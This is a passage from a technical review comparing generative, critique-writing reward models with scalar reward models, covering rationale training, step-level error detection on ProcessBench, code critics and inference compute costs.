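Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *Generative Reward Models*, that written reasoning helps on unfamiliar inputs. They trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same preference pairs. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs on general requests, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic.

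No person or larger model wrote rationales for their main judge. They adapted a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning:

1. Prompt the model to compare two responses, write a rationale and give a verdict.
2. Sort the rationales by whether the verdict matches the preference label.
3. Train the model to favour the rationales that led to correct verdicts over those that led to wrong ones.
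4. Repeat with the updated model on the next third of the dataset.

The third step uses the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(o^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(o^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(o^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(o^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with both responses, $o^+$ is a rationale with a correct verdict, and $o^-$ is a rationale with a wrong verdict. $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$.

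The wrong rationales were essential. When Mahan and colleagues discarded them and fine-tuned the model to imitate only the correct ones, accuracy on UltraFeedback was 67.4%, no better than before training. The model could already write such rationales, so imitating them probably taught it little.

The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on RewardBench, which was unfamiliar. The generative judges' scores pool 32 votes.

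| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench Reasoning after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Bradley-Terry scalar model | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Answer-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Judge trained on its own rationales | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

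On familiar data, the judge that writes rationales matched the scalar model on UltraFeedback and trailed it by about 4 points on UltraInteract. Raychev and colleagues, also testing on familiar data, found that their reasoning judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges at every size they studied, but another generative judge had supplied the test labels.

After training on UltraFeedback, the answer-only judge did about as well as the reasoning judge in RewardBench's Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. The reasoning judge's advantage came mostly from Safety, where it scored 91.0. The best Safety score for a model without written reasoning was 81.8, from PairRM, a reward model that reads both responses together.

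After training on UltraInteract, the gap appeared on Reasoning instead. The scalar model did worse than guessing, so it must have learned to favor some feature that is more common in RewardBench's rejected responses. That feature may be format, because the benchmark's preferred and rejected mathematics solutions present their answers differently.

In the other three categories, the untrained judge did best, scoring 78.0. The judge trained on its own rationales scored 75.0, and Mahan and colleagues report that the scalar and answer-only models struggled. Training on mathematics and code therefore did not improve the reasoning judge on chat or safety, but it lost less of the original Llama model's ability than the other trained models did.

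According to the paper's summary, the reasoning judge scored 10 to 45% higher than the scalar models on unfamiliar tasks. These appear to be relative differences, not percentage points, because the summary also reports that the untrained judge scored up to 36% lower on familiar tasks, which matches 68.8 against 94 only as a ratio. If so, the scalar models scored about 75 on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and about 55 after training on UltraInteract.

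Voting over several rationales accounts for part of the reasoning judge's lead. With one rationale per pair, the reasoning judge trained on UltraFeedback scored between 78.3 and 79.2 on RewardBench, depending on the training round. The answer-only judge scored 78.9, so the two performed about the same without voting. For the reasoning judge trained on UltraInteract, voting added about 5 points to the overall RewardBench score, which is too little to explain its 16-point lead over the answer-only judge in the Reasoning category.

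### When the rationales come from elsewhere

Writing a rationale doesn't protect a judge on unfamiliar inputs by itself. Mahan and colleagues also trained judges on rationales from a model that already knew the right choice and only had to explain it. These are the results with 32 votes after each round of training on UltraInteract:

| Round | UltraInteract | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
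| 2 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Accuracy on familiar data rose to match that of the judge trained on its own rationales, but accuracy on RewardBench fell far below the untrained judge's. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales this judge learned from were too different from anything it would write unaided, so it could reproduce them on familiar cases but wrote something else on new ones. They also used a learning rate twenty times higher for these judges than for the others, which could also explain the drop, since large updates can make a model lose more of its earlier abilities.

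Rationales from stronger models gave mixed results. Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned judges on UltraFeedback with correct rationales. The judge trained only on its own rationales reached a RewardBench accuracy of 77.1, compared with 70.5 for the judge trained only on GPT-4's. A third judge trained on GPT-4's rationales in the first round and its own after that, and its accuracy rose from 69.6 to 78.3.

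That recovery suggests that judges should be trained on rationales they generated themselves. But when Llama-3.1-70B supplied the first round of rationales, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1 to 63.4 over the next two rounds, even though the judge was by then training on its own, so a mismatch between teacher and student can't be the whole explanation.

### An advantage without written reasoning

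The answer-only judge in these experiments also beat the scalar model on RewardBench, so some of the advantage must come from something other than reasoning. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *GRAM* by training scalar models and answer-only judges from the same Llama models on 40,000 and on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. With both amounts of data, the scalar model did better on familiar data, while the answer-only judge did better on RewardBench.

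The table gives the accuracy of the 8B models trained on 400,000 pairs. HHH-Alignment is a second unfamiliar benchmark, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar with an added text-generation loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Answer-only judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

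The plain answer-only judge scored 2.5 points lower than the scalar model on familiar data but 5.9 points higher on RewardBench. Wang, Gan and colleagues think a scalar head makes overfitting easy because a capable language model only has to map each response to a number. A judge has the harder task of reading an instruction and two responses in one sequence. The two models therefore differ in how many responses they read at once as well as in their output. Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that seeing both responses isn't the main reason for the gain, because their answer-only judge beat PairRM, which also sees both responses, on RewardBench.

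Continuing to train a scalar model on text generation can recover some of the lost performance. In the table, adding a text-generation loss closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench and nearly all of it on HHH-Alignment. But it made the 3B scalar model worse on all three tests, so the method isn't reliable.

GRAM itself is an answer-only judge with two additions. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write pairs of responses to each prompt. Then, when it learns to choose between "A" and "B", its target for the correct token is a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, a technique called label smoothing. If $d$ is the raw output for the correct token minus the raw output for the wrong one, the loss becomes

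$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The left-hand term has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as $d$ grows. The added term stops this. The total is lowest at $d = 2.2$, where the judge gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, so training no longer pushes the judge towards certainty.

A scalar model could use the same term, since the formula doesn't require text output. Label smoothing alone raised the 8B answer-only judge's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points and the 3B judge's by 0.2, although Wang, Gan and colleagues consider it critical to the full method. Most of GRAM's remaining lead probably comes from learning to write responses first.

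How poorly scalar models perform on unfamiliar inputs also depends on how much their training data covers. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model trained on 26 million curated preference pairs from many sources, leads RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Few benchmark prompts are unfamiliar to a model with such broad training.

### How many labels a critique replaces

A critique can explain the preference that a label only records, so a reward model trained with critiques might need fewer labelled pairs to learn the same thing. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* tested this with a scalar model that reads a critique along with each response. A separate language model writes the critiques for both training and testing.

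The researchers trained a 35B model without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 preference pairs. They then located on this learning curve the accuracy that the same model reached with 5,000 pairs and critiques:

| Critic | Plain pairs needed to match 5,000 pairs with critiques | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama-2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 |
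| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The paper reports that one good critique is as useful for training as about 40 preference pairs without critiques. Each pair with critiques has two, one for each response, so the figure is closer to 20 pairs per critique.

Poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate. On RewardBench Reasoning, a 7B reward model scored 54.5% without critiques, 43.1% with critiques from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. Critiques from Command R+ helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 training pairs. By about 200,000 pairs, models with and without them performed about equally well.

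The estimate of how many plain pairs one pair with a critique can replace comes from a setting where plain pairs helped little. With 5,000 pairs and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, the 35B model scored only 38% on Chat, below chance, yet its average still exceeded that of the plain model trained on 200,000 pairs. The plain model's accuracy must therefore have risen fairly slowly with more data, and when it does, even a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a huge number of pairs.

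The critic also does part of the judging at test time. To see how much it contributed, the researchers asked Command R+ to score each response directly from 0 to 10. It was right on only 6.7% of Reasoning pairs, and they conclude that the reward model gained more than the critic's own knowledge. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the low figure probably means the critic often gave both responses the same score, which counted as a failure. The test is therefore weak evidence of what the critic knew.

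Critiques helped much less when the reward model started from Command R, which had already learned from many human preferences. It scored 90.3% on Reasoning without critiques, and every critic's critiques lowered that score. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped only on Chat Hard, where they raised accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5%.

### Critiques without a teacher

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which writes a critique and then produces a score through a scalar head, as Critique-out-Loud does. But Critic-RM learns from critiques written by its own base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than by a separate model.

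To produce training data for Critic-RM, the base model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. Critic-RM trains only on pairs where the preferred response has the higher average score. The base model then either summarises the critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. In the first epoch, training uses only the critique loss. In the second, the weight on the Bradley-Terry loss rises gradually from 0 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing improves with more training, while a scalar head soon overfits. They found that reversing the order lowered accuracy.

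They trained the alternatives on the same preference pairs from the same base model, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available. These are the RewardBench scores with a single critique:

| Reward model | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Scalar with synthetic critiques | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
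| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM scores 3.2 to 4.1 points higher than the scalar model, which Yu and colleagues report as a relative gain of 3.7 to 4.7%. As in Mahan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, the largest gain is on Safety, not on Reasoning. The method from *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* adds only 0.9 points here, so its large reduction in the labels needed doesn't seem to carry over to a stronger base model with better data.

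Yu and colleagues also plotted learning curves with 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the data, and report that Critic-RM needed only 10% of the labels to surpass the scalar model. Much of this is because the model it starts from can already judge responses. Without any preference training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scores 84.0 on RewardBench when prompted to judge, only 2.4 points below the scalar model trained on the full data. A model that learns to judge in writing can build on this ability, while a new scalar head starts with random weights.

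Critic-RM's advantage on unfamiliar data varied by test. The version with ranked critiques beat the scalar model by 4.6 points on CrossEval, a benchmark of tasks that often combine two skills. That was slightly more than its lead on RewardBench. On two other tests, it led by only 1.9 and 1.1 points. The scalar model scored 70.1 on CrossEval, below the untrained judge's 71.8, so it had again lost some of the base model's ability during preference training.

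Few studies report learning curves for both kinds of model trained from the same base on the same data. GRAM and Critic-RM do, but GRAM's model writes no rationale and Critic-RM's keeps a scalar head. Neither study covers the generative judges that now perform best, which write their verdicts as text and are trained with reinforcement learning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained such judges on HelpSteer3-Preference but had to start them from a different base model than their scalar models.

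### Counting all the data

A judge trained on 5,000 labels and 10,000 critiques by GPT-4 has received far more supervision than a scalar model trained on 5,000 labels, even if its developers paid for the same number of human judgments. Using critiques from a stronger model reduces annotation costs, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to use.

A reward model's training data also includes any general preference labels it learned from before being adapted to a task. Wang, Gan and colleagues report that GRAM reached 75.6% on a summarisation task with 3,000 labels from that task, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on 92,000. But GRAM had already learned from 400,000 general labelled pairs, so it had seen more than four times as many labels in total. A developer who can download and adapt GRAM still needs fewer new labels, because the general ones have already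 been collected.

In a cleaner test, the models had only 5,000 summarisation labels and no general ones. Accuracy was 56.5% without the stage of learning to write responses and 71.6% with it. It was 67.4% when that stage contained no summaries and 74.7% when it contained only summaries. Unlabelled text can therefore replace some labels, especially when it is similar to the text being judged. *GRAM-R²* (2025) extends the approach to a judge that writes rationales, using unlabelled data to teach it to reason.

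Some comparisons of training data are misleading because they count only the data used in the last stage of training. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a judge of individual solution steps needed only 8,000 step labels to beat scalar models trained on orders of magnitude more. But that judge also learned from synthetic data. Likewise, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on 20,000 examples, but its base model, Qwen3, had already learned to reason from other data.

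Human labels may add little when the base model is recent. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge without them. For each pair of responses, the model samples eight verdicts, and a program combines their average with the consensus from earlier rounds to make a provisional label. The model earns a reward when its verdict matches that label, plus a small bonus when its critique resembles its other critiques of the pair.

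| Training of Qwen3-8B | Human labels | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 70.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 70.7 |
| GRPO on labelled verdicts | Yes | 72.5 |
| GRPO on majority verdicts | No | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | No | 73.5 |

Human labels raised the average by only 1.6 points, while ConsistRM raised it by 2.6 without them. Liang and colleagues didn't train a scalar model. A scalar model could not use this method from the start because a new scalar head has no prior judgments to compare against. If the base model makes the same mistake in most of its verdicts, ConsistRM's provisional label will be wrong, and training will reinforce the mistake.

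## Catching errors in mathematical solutions and code

In theory, critiques should help most in mathematics and code, where one wrong step can spoil an otherwise good solution and a judge can often find the error by redoing that step. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared generative and scalar reward models, the generative ones already did better on mathematics and code, but the benchmarks only tested whether a model could pick the better of two responses. A judge can do that without knowing where the worse response went wrong, so other tests require it to find the error.

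### Whole solutions and single steps

*ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative judges in three formats. Its outcome reward model gives only a verdict on whether the solution is correct, as GenRM does. Its process reward model labels each step as correct or incorrect before giving an overall verdict, and a reasoning version also writes a rationale before each label. Discriminative process reward models score every step without writing anything.

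Judging each step matters because a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step, and a reward that checks only the answer would miss the error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest error in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

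The resulting benchmark has 3,400 solutions. For each one, a judge must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because a step that reasons correctly from a wrong value is hard to call either right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed on where the error was. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, possibly including some of the hardest.

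The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the erroneous step, and $b$ is the percentage of correct solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 0. With $a = 30$ and $b = 90$, the score is 45, compared with an ordinary average of 60.

In the first results, training mattered more than writing a critique, at least for small models. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a classifier on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions in which people labelled each step, and it scored 56.5. When they instead prompted the same base model to write eight critiques and took a vote, it scored 19.9. Much stronger models did well with prompting alone, such as o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, which scored 87.9.

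Other open process reward models scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues think the problem lies in the labels used to train these models. A common labeling method counts a step as good if continuations from it reach the correct answer, but a language model can reach the correct answer despite a wrong step.

### Redoing a step

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution under review correctly subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208°. It then applies the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$ to get $\cos 208° = \cos(-28°) = \cos 28°$.

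The judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the identity $\cos(180° - \theta) = \cos\theta$ at $\theta = 30°$. The identity is false because $\cos 30° = \sqrt3/2$ and $\cos 150° = -\sqrt3/2$. The judge gave the correct version, $\cos(180° - \theta) = -\cos\theta$, and identified the step containing the error. The answer to the problem is 152, because $\cos 208° = \cos(360° - 208°) = \cos 152°$.

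Redoing the arithmetic would not have exposed this error, since 180 − 208 is −28. The judge had to check the identity that the calculation assumed. If it had accepted that identity, it would have reached the same wrong result as the solver and seemed to confirm it.

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a judge repeats the solver's mistake. The problem gives the weights of Cindy's French, English, history, mathematics and science books, and the mathematics and science books weigh 2 pounds each. The solver assumes, without support from the problem, that she has two mathematics books and two science books. When the judge checks a later step, which gives the weight of the English book as 3 pounds, it correctly accepts the step but lists the two mathematics books and two science books as facts from the problem statement. A judge that checked the total weight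 against this list would accept 21 pounds, when the correct answer is 17.

The judge can also make mistakes in its own calculations. *Process Reward Models That Think* gives an example in which a model found a wrong step in a solution about a continued fraction, then tried to confirm the fraction's value. Its algebra correctly gave $\sqrt2$, but its numerical check gave about 2.414, and it got stuck in a loop trying to reconcile the two.

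A judge can identify the step that contains an error without understanding the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly identified the faulty step in a solution to a problem about handshakes, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The paper therefore gives credit only if the critic's correction also leads to a valid solution. ProcessBench's standard score doesn't require a correction.

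### StepWiser

To train a model to judge single steps, developers first have to decide where each step begins and ends. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) lists this as one of the main open problems for generative process reward models. Many projects split solutions at blank lines, which can separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation. They fine-tuned the policy on these examples to mark the chunks as it writes. The 7B policy's average number of steps fell from 9.9 to 6.8, while its accuracy on MATH problems stayed at 73.3%.

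They labelled the chunks automatically. The policy wrote 16 continuations from the end of each chunk, and a program counted how many reached the correct answer. If the count falls sharply after a chunk, the chunk probably contains an error. With $Q$ as the success rate after the chunk and $Q'$ as the rate before it, they tried three rules for calling a chunk good:

- **Absolute:** $Q > 0$, so one success is enough.
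- **Ratio:** $Q/Q'$ is above a threshold, which was 0.7 for the 7B model.
- **Combined:** $Q + \alpha A > 0$, where $A$ is the change in the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds, and $\alpha$ was 0.8 for the 7B model.

The rules disagree when a chunk does damage without making success impossible:

| Successes out of 16, before → after | Absolute | Ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
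| 2 → 8 | Good | Good | Good |
| 12 → 6 | Good | Bad | Good |
| 12 → 1 | Good | Bad | Bad |

The judge, also called StepWiser, starts from the same model as the policy. It reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. It is trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Good chunks outnumbered bad ones in training, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues removed good chunks until the numbers were equal. Without this step, the 7B judge's ProcessBench score was 47.9 instead of 60.5. The judge also tended to give the same verdict in all four of its samples for a chunk, which makes every advantage zero, so the judge learns nothing from that chunk. The team loosened one of GRPO's limits on how far an update can go, which kept the verdicts more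 varied.

The procedure takes a lot of compute. On eight A100 GPUs, labelling the chunks took about 14 days for the 7B model, and training the judge took another 5 days.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues then removed the written reasoning and the reinforcement learning in turn. All the judges in this table learned from the ratio labels:

| Judge | ProcessBench, 1.5B | ProcessBench, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
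| Written reasoning, supervised training | 23.1 | – |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning raised the judge's score by 10.2 points at 1.5B parameters and 12.2 at 7B. Adding written reasoning raised it by only another 1.9 points at 1.5B, but by 12.6 at 7B. About half of the 7B judge's lead over the supervised baseline therefore came from reinforcement learning. The size of that lead is uncertain because the paper lists the baseline's score as 35.7 in one table and 38.7 in another. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues think the larger model gained more from reasoning because it was better at reasoning to begin with.

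Reasoning alone did not help the 1.5B judge. The version in the second row, trained to imitate rationales that had ended in the right verdict, did slightly worse than the judge that wrote no rationale.

At 7B, reasoning helped almost only on solutions with a wrong final answer. Averaged over the four subsets, the full judge located the first error in 58.9% of these solutions, compared with 39.8% for the version without reasoning. On solutions with the correct final answer, the two were nearly equal, at 62.8% and 61.8%. This fits the argument for critiques, because redoing a step should mainly help a judge find errors.

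None of these judges has a scalar head. The verdict-only versions output a single token, so the experiment isolates the effect of reasoning but doesn't compare text with a scalar score. Zheng and colleagues' classifier does have an added output layer. It scores 56.5, far above the 39.7 of the best supervised baseline in *StepWiser* and not far below StepWiser's own best score of 61.9. The comparison is rough, because the classifier started from a model specialised in mathematics and *StepWiser* groups the solutions by their final answers when calculating the score. But it suggests that human labels and a stronger base model can make up for much of what a classifier loses by not writing out its reasoning.

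StepWiser's large lead on ProcessBench shrank when Xiong, Zhao and colleagues used the judges to guide a policy. The policy wrote one chunk at a time and retried each rejected chunk up to five times. Averaged over two test sets, the 7B policy solved 57.4% of problems alone, 61.5% with the best verdict-only judge and 63.3% with StepWiser. StepWiser also rejected more text than the other judges, which the researchers read as a sign of better error detection. An overly strict judge would reject more text too, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

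Written reasoning may add less where a judge can't recompute anything. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained judges to find false sentences in answers to everyday questions. Adding a written reasoning step raised the judges' F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, only from 0.324 to 0.338. However, the small gain may instead be due to the training method, since both versions had only supervised training and StepWiser's reasoning did not help without reinforcement learning.

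### ThinkPRM

Supervised training can produce a good judge of individual solution steps if the starting model already reasons well. *Process Reward Models That Think* shows this with ThinkPRM, whose base models had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

To produce ThinkPRM's training data, QwQ-32B-Preview checked solutions from PRM800K step by step. The researchers kept 1,000 fairly short rationales that agreed with the human label on every step. These rationales cover about 8,000 step labels. The classifier in the main comparison has the same base model but was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K, about 90 times as many. The 8,000 figure excludes labels used to reject other rationales, so ThinkPRM used somewhat more labels than that.

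The step labels improved the rationales as well as the verdicts. When the researchers required only the final verdict to be right, 128,000 rationales passed the filter instead of 65,000, but a judge trained on this larger set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions.

On ProcessBench's two hardest subsets, the 14B base model scored 72.8 and 67.8 when prompted to judge, and 87.3 and 85.7 after this training. Part of the gain came because training cut the share of outputs with no usable verdict from between 13% and 19% to 2.3%. The prompted model had often reasoned too long or repeated itself in those outputs. ThinkPRM led the classifier by at most 8 points. These scores can't be compared with StepWiser's. The paper's scores for random guessing, 39.1 on one subset and 32.7 on the other, suggest that ThinkPRM was scored on a yes-or-no verdict for the whole solution.

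ThinkPRM's advantage in choosing among solutions was largest on harder problems, which supports the argument for critiques. The advantage also held in subjects outside ThinkPRM's training data, where it beat the classifier by 8 percentage points on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. These tests are small, so the leads amount to only about seven of 86 physics questions and nine of 200 programming problems.

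The classifier trained on 98,000 mathematical solutions, which may partly explain its weakness on physics and code. When the researchers trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 rationales instead of 1,000, it improved on MATH problems but got worse on unfamiliar subjects. They also trained classifiers on as few as 1,000 solutions, but they report those scores only on ProcessBench, so we can't tell whether training on fewer solutions would have helped with physics and code.

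Once ThinkPRM had marked one step as wrong, it was also more likely to mark later steps as wrong. This makes no difference when the task is to find the first error. It could matter if a policy received a separate reward for each step, because correct steps after a false alarm would then lose reward too.

### Code

A judge can check a program much as it checks a proof, by tracing the code line by line on a chosen input. Running the program against tests is usually more reliable, so judges that read code are most useful when tests are missing or incomplete.

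In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques pointing out errors in code. To get examples with known errors, people inserted bugs into code that a language model had written and described what they had changed. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer that did not exist.

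Bugs invented by the critique are a particular problem for a reward model because they lower the score of correct code. The study compared CriticGPT with human reviewers and ChatGPT but not with a scalar reward model, so it doesn't show whether writing a critique made the judgment more accurate.

*Process Reward Models That Think* compares its critique-writing model, ThinkPRM, with classifiers on a programming test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote several solutions to each of 200 problems from LiveCodeBench, and each judge helped to select one. ThinkPRM beat both the classifier trained on PRM800K and Qwen2.5-7B-Math-PRM, a classifier trained on a large number of automatic labels. All of these judges were trained only on mathematics, so the test measures how well their skills carry over to code. A classifier trained on programs might do much better.

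The generative models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference also did better on code than the scalar models, but they started from a stronger reasoning model. Neither comparison shows how much of the advantage on code comes from the written reasoning.

### Scoring a solution without the question

A judge needs to use the question to confirm that a solution answers it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed or altered parts of the input to existing reward models to test whether the models use the question. They mainly tested Skywork's 1.5B process reward model, which gives each step a scalar score.

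The reward model chose solutions almost as well without the question. The policy solved 64.4% of problems with one attempt, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. When the reward model chose among 16 attempts, the average rose to 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Removing the first half of each solution, rather than the question, lowered the average to 65.5%. However, the reward model added only 2.1 points with nothing removed, so the test left little room for a large drop.

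Xu and colleagues also found that the scores themselves changed least when they removed the question, more when they replaced it with one from another problem, and most when they altered its numbers. They conclude that reward models check whether the text is consistent, not whether the solution follows from the problem.

Some of these results do not necessarily show a flaw in the models. Solutions often restate the numbers and the goal of the problem, so a model may not need to see the question separately. A good verifier should also lower its score when the numbers in the question change, because the solution is then wrong. The result for swapped questions is harder to explain, because a solution to a different problem is just as wrong, yet swapping the question affected the scores less than altering its numbers did.

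Xu and colleagues did not test a judge that writes critiques. Such a judge could restate the question and check each step of the solution against it, but the example of Cindy's books shows that the judge may instead copy the solver's version of the question.

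## Cost at inference and accuracy under an equal compute budget

Writing a critique uses computing power that a developer could use for other things, such as generating more solutions to choose from. A fair comparison therefore gives scalar models and judges that write critiques the same total compute budget. Researchers have made this comparison mainly in mathematics, where scalar models give more accurate results at small budgets, but written verification is more accurate at large ones.

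### What one judgment costs

A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters processes 600 tokens to score a 200-token prompt and a 400-token response. A judge of the same size that also writes an 800-token rationale processes 1,400. If it writes 32 rationales, it can read the input once and reuse the stored results, so the total is 600 + 32 × 800 = 26,200 tokens, about 44 times as many as the scalar model.

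*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with $P$ parameters performs $2P$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each token it generates. Reading a token takes about the same number. At 16 billion FLOPs per token, the scalar model needs about 10 trillion FLOPs. Writing one rationale raises the total to 22 trillion, and writing 32 raises it to 419 trillion.

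The difference in time is larger, because a model processes input faster than it generates output. A graphics processor (GPU) can process all the input tokens together, since they are available from the start. Each generated token depends on the tokens before it, so an 800-token rationale takes 800 runs through the model, one after another, and each run has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. If the GPU's memory delivers 2 terabytes a second, each generated token takes at least 8 milliseconds and the whole rationale at least 6.4 seconds. Wu and colleagues timed their 8B judge at 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one, 230 times as long.

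Writing several texts at once recovers some of this time, because each read of the weights then serves all of them. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a 32B model on a single H100 GPU. The model took 273 seconds to write one solution to a competition problem and 288 seconds to write four. But 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds and 128 took 5,514, so the time saved per solution stops growing once the GPU is fully occupied.

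### What pairwise judging adds

A group of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For 8 responses that is 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders to counter order bias. Judging 16 responses in both orders takes 240 calls.

This table applies the token counts above to a group of 8 responses. A pairwise input has 1,000 tokens because it includes two responses.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
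|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 4,800 | 0 |
| Pointwise judge, one rationale each | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| Pointwise judge, 32 rationales each | 4,800 | 204,800 |
| Pairwise judge, each pair once | 28,000 | 22,400 |
| Pairwise judge, each pair in both orders | 56,000 | 44,800 |

The policy wrote 3,200 tokens to produce the 8 responses, so a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders writes 14 times as many tokens as the policy. Comparing each response with a shared anchor response instead would reduce the 56 calls to 8, or to 16 with both orders.

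### More solutions or more checking

Singhi and colleagues asked whether a fixed compute budget is better used to verify solutions or to generate more of them. Their baseline was majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer, without needing a reward model.

They measure compute as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of rationales per solution, and $\lambda$ is the length of a rationale divided by the length of a solution. The unit is the cost of writing one solution. With $\lambda = 2$, checking 16 solutions 32 times each costs 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, so majority voting could use 1,040 solutions for the same price.

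For their main test, Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rationales from GPT-4o to verify solutions in the manner of GenRM. With 32 rationales per solution, the verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But once they counted the compute used to generate the rationales, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy.

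The comparison was repeated with other models and tests, including AIME, which consists of competition problems like those in MATH, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Some of the verifiers were ordinary models that were given a prompt but not fine-tuned.

| Model | Test | Compute needed to match majority voting | Gain over majority voting at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
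| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% for 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% for 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double for 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% for 64× |
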